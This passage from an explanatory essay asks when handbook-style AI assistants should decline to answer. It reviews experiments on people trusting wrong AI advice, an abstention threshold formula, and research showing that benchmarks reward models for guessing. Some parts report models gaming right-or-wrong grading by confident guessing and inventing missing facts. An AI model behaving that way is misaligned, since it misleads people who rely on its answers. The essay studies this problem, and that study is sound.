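Money made people decline somewhat more often, both with and without AI advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect among people with the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. Money had a clearer effect on how people used the advice. In experiment 3, it cut the average number of requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Among people with AI, it raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points in each experiment.

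Even so, people with AI answered far too often. Based on the averages from experiment 3 and the payment rule, participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and those without AI about 3 cents, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### What deliberately wrong advice can show

The advice was almost always wrong, so the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be explained by people learning the answers. People became willing to answer, and much more confident, without gaining the knowledge to justify it.

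Trusting an unfamiliar assistant on a film question may be a reasonable habit that failed in this case, although Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that, and many had probably used assistants that were usually right. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

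The accuracy figures also don't estimate how AI affects people's accuracy in ordinary use. If the advice had been right 90% of the time, the same readiness to follow it would have made participants far more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually correct. They also counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know". Some participants may have wanted to finish quickly, leaving a blank when they had no AI and copying the advice when they did. That is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because the effect was just as large when wrong answers cost money.

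The experiments do resemble ordinary use when the documents don't answer the question. Suppose the handbook assistant is right about 95% of the questions the handbook covers. Employees then have good reason to trust it, and they will probably also trust its answer about part-time leave, which is a guess. An assistant's good record on covered questions can therefore make its unsupported answers more dangerous.

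None of the five experiments included an assistant that declined to answer. They show the harm done by a confident wrong answer, but they don't measure how much of that harm an assistant would prevent by answering "The handbook does not say." People who get that answer might ask the personnel office, or they might ask a less careful chatbot.

### What makes readers more careful

People learn to distrust a bad assistant if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. They varied how often the assistant argued for the right answer in the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time,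 compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so participants had evidently not learned which to trust.

These assistants had instructions to argue for a position, so their answers were pushier than a handbook assistant's would be. But the employee gets less feedback than the luckier participants did. She may not learn that the assistant invented the eight weeks until the company rejects her leave request, and most of her colleagues will never hear about it.

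Visible contradictions also make people warier. Kim and colleagues generated Theta's explanations with commercial AI tools, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory responses and 83% of the consistent ones. This result rests on three questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. The 70% figure is also discouraging, because the explanations in those responses disproved the answers. An invented rule about parental leave may contain no contradiction for readers to notice.

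A system can also state its doubts in words. In their 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues had the fictional search engine begin half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Agreement with the system fell from 81% to 75%, and participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 73%, nearly as high as that of people without AI. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

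*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much larger effects of wording on trivia questions. People relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They could either use the model's answer or look it up themselves, so a hedge gave them an obvious reason to look it up. The medical participants had to settle on a yes or no, and the system's answer came with a full explanation and links. The employee's situation resembles both, because she can ask the personnel office but still gets a number from a hedged answer.

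In the medical experiment, hedges were added at random to right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues instead tested wording that matched the model's internal confidence. They collected ratings of explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only those in which the phrase matched the model's confidence in that answer. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. This is less of a problem with the handbook question, because an employee who doubts the answer can call the personnel office.

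General warnings about errors seem to be the least effective measure, though they are among the easiest to deploy. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to assistants that organizations offer to customers, patients or employees, and found the weakest and most mixed results for these warnings. In one trial, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. For example, a handbook assistant could carry a note that it often applies full-time rules to part-time staff.

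Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most studies measure only whether people rely on an answer. Few record whether people doubted it or tried to check it and failed. Field studies of organizations' own assistants are rare, so nobody knows how often employees check what a real handbook assistant tells them.

### Rejecting correct answers

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct AI answers. In the Theta experiment, participants went against a third of the correct answers that came without explanation or sources, but only a fifth of those that came with both. Some of them took the lack of explanation and sources as a reason to doubt the answer, which misled them when Theta was right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people also wrongly dismissed an AI's confident accusations.

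People's own judgment is not always better, either. When participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Making people more skeptical of everything is therefore a poor remedy. Bo and colleagues, whose work the 2026 review summarizes, tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and giving advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. If a handbook assistant hedged every reply, a full-time employee might stop believing the correct answer of 16 weeks as well as the invented answer of eight.

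In the Theta experiment, sources were the only addition that raised agreement with correct answers while clearly lowering agreement with wrong ones. They can do this because a reader who opens the link can check whether the source supports the answer. If the assistant cites the leave rule to support its answer of eight weeks, an employee who opens the page will find that the rule is about full-time staff. But she has to open it, and most of Theta's users never opened a source. If the assistant instead replies that the handbook gives no rule for part-time staff, she learns this without opening the page, provided that the assistant says so only when it is true.

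## When is declining better than answering, and is it a requirement?

Whether the assistant should reply "eight weeks" or "I found no rule for part-time staff" depends on how likely the number is to be right and how much harm it would do if wrong. A short calculation combining the two shows when declining is better, and helps to test the larger claim that any system answering from documents must be able to decline.

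### The threshold

Give a correct answer a score of 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Declining always scores 0, so answering is better only when this expression is above 0. Rearranged, the condition is

p > t, where t = L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty for errors, the threshold t is 0 and any guess is worth making. If the penalty for an error equals the gain from a correct answer (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9.

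Chow, whose 1957 machine for reading characters had a rejection channel, analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit that paper with the classic approach of penalizing errors to control abstention, and apply it to language models. They also show that giving partial credit for a blank has the same effect. A student who earns 75% credit for leaving a question blank should answer only when more than 75% sure, just as if each error lost three points.

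In this rule, p is the probability that the answer is true, whether or not the documents support it. Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant how many days there are in a leap year. The answer probably isn't in the handbook, but the model is very likely to get it right, so the rule favors answering. For questions about a company's own rules, p is usually low when the documents lack evidence, as in the retail test described earlier.

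### What an error costs

A wrong answer about parental leave does little damage if the employee checks with the personnel office before making plans. One rough way to set the penalty is therefore

L = harm of an uncaught error × share of errors that users fail to catch

where the unit of harm is the benefit of one correct answer. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If users miss 30% of errors, L is 3 and the threshold is 75%. If they miss 90%, L is 9 and the threshold is 90%. The right threshold thus depends on the readers as well as the subject. The experiments on reliance suggest that people who can't judge an answer themselves miss well over 30% of errors, though nobody has measured the share for staff handbooks.

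The formula simplifies in several ways. An error the employee catches still wastes time, which raises L a little. Declining also causes a loss, because the employee has to ask someone else. If that loss is c, the threshold falls to (L − c) ÷ (1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.2, for example, it falls from 75% to 70%.

Wrong answers also do more harm on some questions than on others. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. A handbook assistant might reasonably answer a question about the cafeteria's opening hours when it has a 60% chance of being right, but decline one about grounds for dismissal even when it has a 90% chance.

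### A batch of 100 questions

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant receives 100 questions. The context supports an answer to 70 of them, and the assistant gets 90% of those right. It can only guess at the other 30, and 10% of its guesses are right. If it answers everything, it gets 63 of the supported questions and three of the unsupported ones right, so 66 answers are correct and 34 are wrong.

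An evidence check judges whether the context is sufficient, meaning that it holds enough information to answer the question definitively. With a perfect check, the system would decline exactly the 30 unsupported questions, leaving 63 correct answers and seven wrong ones.

With a less reliable check, the assistant might decline 80% of the unsupported questions and wrongly decline 10% of the supported ones. That would be 24 unsupported questions and seven supported ones, or 31 in total. On average, it would answer 56.7 of the remaining 63 supported questions correctly and 6.3 incorrectly. Of the remaining six unsupported questions, it would answer 0.6 correctly and 5.4 incorrectly.

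| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 66 | 34 | 0 | 100% | 34% | 66 | −36 |
| Perfect check | 63 | 7 | 30 | 70% | 10% | 63 | 42 |
| Imperfect check | 57.3 | 11.7 | 31 | 69% | 17% | 57.3 | 22.2 |

With no penalty, always answering scores highest, because the perfect check declines three questions that a guess would have got right. At L = 3, always answering scores −36, which is worse than never answering. The perfect check scores higher than always answering when 63 − 7L is greater than 66 − 34L, which is when L is above 1/9. The threshold formula gives the same result, since at L = 1/9 t is 10%, the chance that a guess is right. So the assistant should decline these 30 questions even if the penalty for an error is only slightly more than a ninth of the credit for a correct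 answer. The imperfect check also loses some good answers, so it beats always answering only when L is above about 0.39.

Very high penalties change the result again. At L = 9, the perfect check scores 0, because the assistant's supported answers are right 90% of the time and the threshold is also 90%. The imperfect check scores −48, so an employer with only that check would do better to turn the assistant off or have it display passages without answering.

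The two checks have nearly the same coverage, 70% and 69%, but very different selective risk. How often a system declines is therefore a poor guide to whether it declines the right questions.

The same arithmetic works on published results. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Coverage was 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and selective risk was about 76% and 54%. If errors carry no penalty, o4-mini scores higher, but gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes it once L passes about 0.04. At L = 1 both score below zero, so neither would be much use on questions this hard if errors mattered.

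### The argument in premises

The calculation supports declining under certain conditions. To conclude that a text-grounded system must be able to abstain, one needs something like the following argument:

1. People ask questions that the context does not answer, either because the documents have gaps or because the search step missed a passage.
2. A system that cannot decline answers these questions anyway, and most of those answers are wrong.
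3. Readers fail to catch many of the wrong answers.
4. An uncaught wrong answer does enough harm to put the threshold above the system's chance of guessing right.
5. An evidence check can identify unsupported questions well enough to prevent more harm than it causes by declining good ones.
6. No other measure would prevent the same harm as well, or more cheaply.

If all six are true, the system should be able to decline and should do so when its evidence is insufficient.

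The audits and experiments described earlier support the first three premises, although the second is weaker for subjects that a model may remember well, such as published science. The fourth premise usually holds where guesses are poor, because even a small penalty for errors then makes declining better than answering. It fails when errors are harmless, such as when someone wants title ideas for a staff newsletter.

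The fifth premise is harder to establish. In the batch of 100 questions with L = 3, a check that wrongly declines 10% of supported questions must catch about 52% of the unsupported ones for the assistant to be better than no assistant. In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o abstained on 27% to 61% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the setup. They did not measure how often it declined answerable questions, but if that rate was 10%, GPT-4o would have reached the 52% threshold in some setups and not in others. GPT-4o is an old model, and a separate check may do better than the model's own judgment, but the result shows that the premise needs evidence for each system.

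Critics are most likely to dispute the remaining premise, that nothing other than the ability to decline would work. They can propose at least four alternatives.

### Hedging instead of declining

The assistant could reply, "Part-time staff probably get eight weeks, but please check." The employee would get a possible answer and a warning, and nobody would have to decide exactly when the evidence is too weak to answer from.

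When the documents don't support an answer, however, the warning would have to be extremely effective to justify a guess. A guess that is right 10% of the time is worth giving only if L is below 1/9. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the warning would have to lead users to catch about 99% of the wrong answers. In the experiment on medical questions described earlier, the more effective hedge reduced agreement with the system only from 81% to 75%.

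If an answer would do more harm than good on average, adding a hedge makes it worth giving only if the hedge helps people reject wrong answers while still using right ones. A hedge that makes employees half as likely to act on any answer, right or wrong, halves both the expected benefit and the expected harm, so the answer would still do more harm than good.

Hedging makes more sense when the evidence is partial. Suppose the handbook had a general clause that gave part-time staff benefits in proportion to their hours "unless otherwise specified". The reply "Probably eight weeks, under the general clause on part-time benefits" would then be useful, and might have an 80% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining. They acknowledge that this scoring is deliberately simple and would need adapting for hedged answers that begin "I would guess".

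An assistant that hedges only its weak answers must be able to identify them, so it needs much the same evidence check as one that declines. The designer can then decide whether the assistant should hedge or decline in each case.

### Showing sources and letting users check

A source helps readers more than a hedge does because it gives them a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. But participants in the Theta experiment still agreed with 68% of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. If that is the share of errors that go uncaught, and the harm stays at ten, L is 6.8 and the threshold is about 87%. The 68% is probably too high for ordinary use, since the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. But it would have to fall to about 1% for a guess with a 10% chance of being right to be worth giving.

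Citing sources also helps least when the rule is missing from the documents. The assistant can only cite a page about something else, and an employee who notices the mismatch still won't know whether a part-time rule exists elsewhere.

Showing sources works better for the seven wrong answers that would remain even with a perfect check. In those cases, the context supports a correct answer, but the assistant has misread it. Declining unsupported questions doesn't prevent this mistake, but an employee who opens the right page can catch it, which is a good reason to use both measures.

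### Improving retrieval

Many questions are unanswerable because the search did not find a document that contains the answer, as in the TyDi QA collection described earlier. Better search would let the system give supported answers to some of these questions, which is better for the employee than any form of declining.

Suppose better search finds the missing passage for half of the 30 unsupported questions in the batch of 100. An assistant that always answers would then get 78 right and 22 wrong, and its score at L = 3 would rise from −36 to 12. That is still below the 22.2 that the old search scored with the imperfect check. If better search finds three-quarters of the missing passages, always answering scores 36, which beats the old search with the check. Adding the same check to the better search raises the score to about 46.

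Improving retrieval can therefore help more than adding a mediocre evidence check, and a company with poor search should probably do that first. Better retrieval reduces the need for abstention but doesn't remove it, because search can't find a rule that nobody wrote. At L = 3, the imperfect check remains worthwhile if more than about 3% of questions are unsupported. Below that level, withholding good answers does more harm than the check prevents by stopping errors.

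### Waiting for accuracy to rise

Although models have improved quickly, OpenAI argues that their accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever their size or their search and reasoning abilities, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can determine. On that view, even much better models will still need to decline some questions. The company also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

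The case for declining is even stronger for systems that answer from documents. If an assistant reads perfectly, it gets all 70 supported questions right. If it also guesses on the other 30 and gets 3 right, it has 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones. At L = 3 it scores −8, which is worse than having no assistant. To justify guessing at that penalty, it would need to be right more than 75% of the time about rules it has never seen.

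Better accuracy can raise the penalty, because employees may stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right. Suppose the share of errors they miss rises from 30% to 90%, which raises L from 3 to 9. The perfect reader then scores −170, worse than the −36 of the less accurate assistant whose users were more careful. A change that large is extreme, but it shows why a system that reads well still needs to handle missing evidence.

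Models may get better at abstaining over time. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's closed-book test fell sharply within a year, and future models may recognize gaps in documents without being specially designed to. That would be a reason to spend less on separate evidence checks, but models would still need the ability to abstain. This ability doesn't always require a more capable model. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

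### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that systems that answer from documents must be able to decline can mean, in its strong form, that no such system is trustworthy without this ability. A weaker version is that declining is one safeguard among several, and designers should include it where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The claim that every system that answers from documents must be able to decline is too broad. A lawyer who reads every cited case before relying on it will catch most errors, so L is small even if the tool never declines. Some systems receive only questions that their documents answer, as in the original SQuAD test. When a wrong answer does almost no harm, a guess may be better than no answer.

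The evidence best supports a claim between the weak and strong readings, which is that a system needs a way to decline if it takes open-ended questions from people who cannot easily check its answers and would suffer from a wrong one. The weak reading is safe, but it makes declining sound too optional for a handbook assistant. Employees can ask it anything and usually don't know the rule, so hedges and sources leave too many errors uncaught. Better search and reading don't help when the handbook has no answer. The language model itself need not be able to decline, because a separate program could check the evidence and block the answer.

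Being able to decline does not by itself make a system trustworthy. One of the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues audited, Ask Practical Law AI, often declined to answer and still hallucinated in many of the answers it gave.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Kalai and colleagues summarize the December 2025 version as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. In the formula, it means that L is greater than 0, but it doesn't specify how large L is. A model that declined only when its chance of being right was below 1% would satisfy the ranking, and so would a model with a threshold of 90%.

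On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The preference for no answer over a wrong one has therefore probably survived.

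How firmly a model should follow such a principle depends on the principle's place in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Guidelines are the weakest, and context alone can override them. The February 2025 version placed "Express uncertainty" at the guideline level, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A company that tells its assistant to be brief and always give employees a definite answer might therefore override a default about admitting uncertainty.

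Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is the constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

These documents describe developers' aims. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Model Spec still includes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In an evaluation before the reorganization, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole document, so they don't show how often the models admit that they lack an answer.

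A company that builds its assistant on OpenAI's models can set a stricter policy. It can instruct the assistant to answer only from the handbook and to tell employees when no passage answers the question. Under the chain of command, this instruction would have developer-level authority and outrank both guidelines and users' requests. But the model may not always follow it. In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o still answered many unanswerable questions under a similar instruction.

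## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A wrong answer about parental leave is usually worse than no answer, so the assistant should tell the part-time employee that it found no rule for her. Kalai and colleagues, who applied the threshold rule to language models, give two reasons why so many models answer anyway, in a September 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. First, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, leads to false statements even if the text contains none. Second, the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Other researchers point to the training that teaches models to reason step by step.

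### Writing and judging

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, and pretraining adjusts those probabilities to match real text. Kalai and colleagues ask how often such a model will produce errors if all its training text is true. To find out, they compare generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from real text and the other half come at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test without further training. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

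error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's own output is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V| ÷ |E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up.

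The proof covers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1 ÷ |E|. That error makes up only half of 1 ÷ |E| of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement a probability at or below the cutoff of 1 ÷ |E|. A calibrated model gives the statements at or below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can take up only a little of that total, at most 1 ÷ |E| each, and the rest goes to errors.

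Suppose, for example, that a model never saw a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, for a misclassification rate of 50%. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is 0 because no reply has a probability above the cutoff. The bound is 2 × 50% − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

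Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", although real text would give the date. It never makes an error. Its misclassification rate is still 50%, but it puts all its probability on a reply that real text doesn't give, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. A system can therefore avoid errors by declining without contradicting the theorem. The theorem shows that calibrated pretrained models make errors, and in the preprint OpenAI says hallucinations are inevitable only for these "base models". A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

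In this theorem, calibration concerns the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, whereas elsewhere it means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. An assistant could state its confidence accurately and still be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because it says "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote its training text. Pretraining keeps this miscalibration (δ) small because it tends to raise or lower all the probabilities above the cutoff together if that would improve the model's predictions.

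According to Kalai and colleagues, adding "I don't know" to the training text would not stop models from guessing. A calibrated model learns to decline a question about as often as the writers of that text do. But those writers decline because of gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn grammar and spelling from examples and apply them to new sentences because they follow patterns. It can't work out a birthday this way, so it can only guess one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which they call the singleton rate.

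The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

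With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on such facts satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. A calibrated model would then be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples the third term is about 12 points, and the bound says much less.

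The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats answers that never appeared in training as if they were drawn at random after training finished. This works because training provides no information about those answers. Any preference the model has among the dates is therefore unrelated to which one is correct. They also describe a program that nearly meets the bound by memorizing every answer it has seen and picking at random when it answers other questions.

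Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the theorem, though a simulation with a small, known set of facts is much simpler than the training of a commercial model.

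The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Rare facts explain only some errors. Articles and books tend to get many mentions, for instance on authors' web pages and in other papers' references, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse tool for storing titles than a database. Models have also miscounted letters, because they receive text in chunks (the name DEEPSEEK becomes D, EEP, SEE and K). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoids this by spelling the word out first.

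### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and truthful, and hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models holds this progress back. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Even if the answer "eight weeks" has only a 2% chance of being right, an assistant will score better on average by giving it than by abstaining.

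"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards as of mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including tests of multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs work. The exception was WildBench, where another model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The grading model is told to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score below an invented answer.

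One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

The proof that guessing maximizes the score is simple and hard to dispute, but the leaderboards' effect on what models do is less certain. Kalai and colleagues note that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores, but they don't measure the effect. A developer can also penalize errors in its own training, whatever the leaderboards reward. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, a developer that makes these training choices itself.

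Later results are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. The closed-book test AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers in its main score, and the lowest hallucination rate on it fell sharply within a year of its launch. Developers may have responded to the scoring or already been working on the problem.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose what they call open-rubric evaluation, in which each question comes with its scoring rule, such as 75% credit for abstaining. If a test hides its penalty for errors, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on what that penalty is. With the penalty stated, a single model could do well under any of them by guessing when errors lose no points and declining when they lose many. They want the main leaderboards to adopt this, because a separate hallucination test does little to discourage guessing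 if the better-known tests still reward it.

They illustrated the idea with all 4,326 questions of the closed-book test SimpleQA and four leading models of the time. To each model they added a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know".

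The table shows each model's results without and with the check. The score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told that errors cost nothing | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
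| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% of the questions to 42%, but its wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell from 44% to 14%. The check removed about four wrong answers for every correct one it lost, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected it.

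When the questions stated the rule, the check improved the results at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero came from a different procedure, however. Abstaining was pointless when errors carried no penalty, so the model instead had to choose the better of its two answers. At L = 1, the check also raised scores when the models were not told about the penalty, so penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile at that level.

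Stating the penalty also changed how the models behaved without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all but one case. But they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

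In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini when the instructions stated no scoring rule. When they said that errors carried no penalty, the share of questions that GPT-5-mini declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model's earlier lead had come from guessing. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so it had been reasonable for the model to decline those questions.

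Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The part-time employee won't add "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" to her question. Her employer could add that line to the assistant's standing instructions, but the results at higher penalties suggest the assistant would still answer too often. An open-rubric score mainly measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, which may differ from how cautious it is by default.

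### What applies to documents

As OpenAI notes in the preprint, the argument about grading applies to any language model, including one that searches documents, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and long documents, also criticizes current tests for mostly assuming that every question has an answer. The study turned answerable questions into unanswerable ones, for example by making the evidence insufficient, and found limited abstention and poor calibration in leading models.

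However, the proof assumes that abstaining always scores zero, which isn't true of some document tests. In SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question is correct and earns full credit. If the model puts the probability that the text lacks the answer at q, and the probability that its best guess is right at p, it should abstain when q is greater than p. An assistant that is 80% sure the handbook has no rule for part-time staff should therefore decline, even under right-or-wrong grading. But guessing can still score higher on average when the guess is probably wrong, as when q is 30% and p is 40%.

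The argument from rare facts is less relevant to documents because it concerns what a model learned in training. This company's leave for part-time staff is an arbitrary fact, and a model that has never seen it can only guess. The theorem therefore helps to explain why "eight weeks" is probably wrong, but not why the assistant fails to detect that the handbook has no such rule. The more general bound does allow for a document in the prompt, and the task is then to judge whether "eight weeks" is a valid reply to the question given the handbook. A careful reader can make that judgment, so a model that reads well could have a low misclassification rate, and the bound would then permit a low error rate too.

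### Reasoning training and missing information

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing when something is missing. Their AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They ran it on 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

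The results varied widely by subject. Some models were nearly perfect on questions nobody knows the answer to, while some almost never abstained on medical cases that lacked essential details. Model size made almost no difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining by 24% on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, where such models usually excel. In some of these problems, the researchers had deleted everything before the final question, and the models often invented the missing facts.

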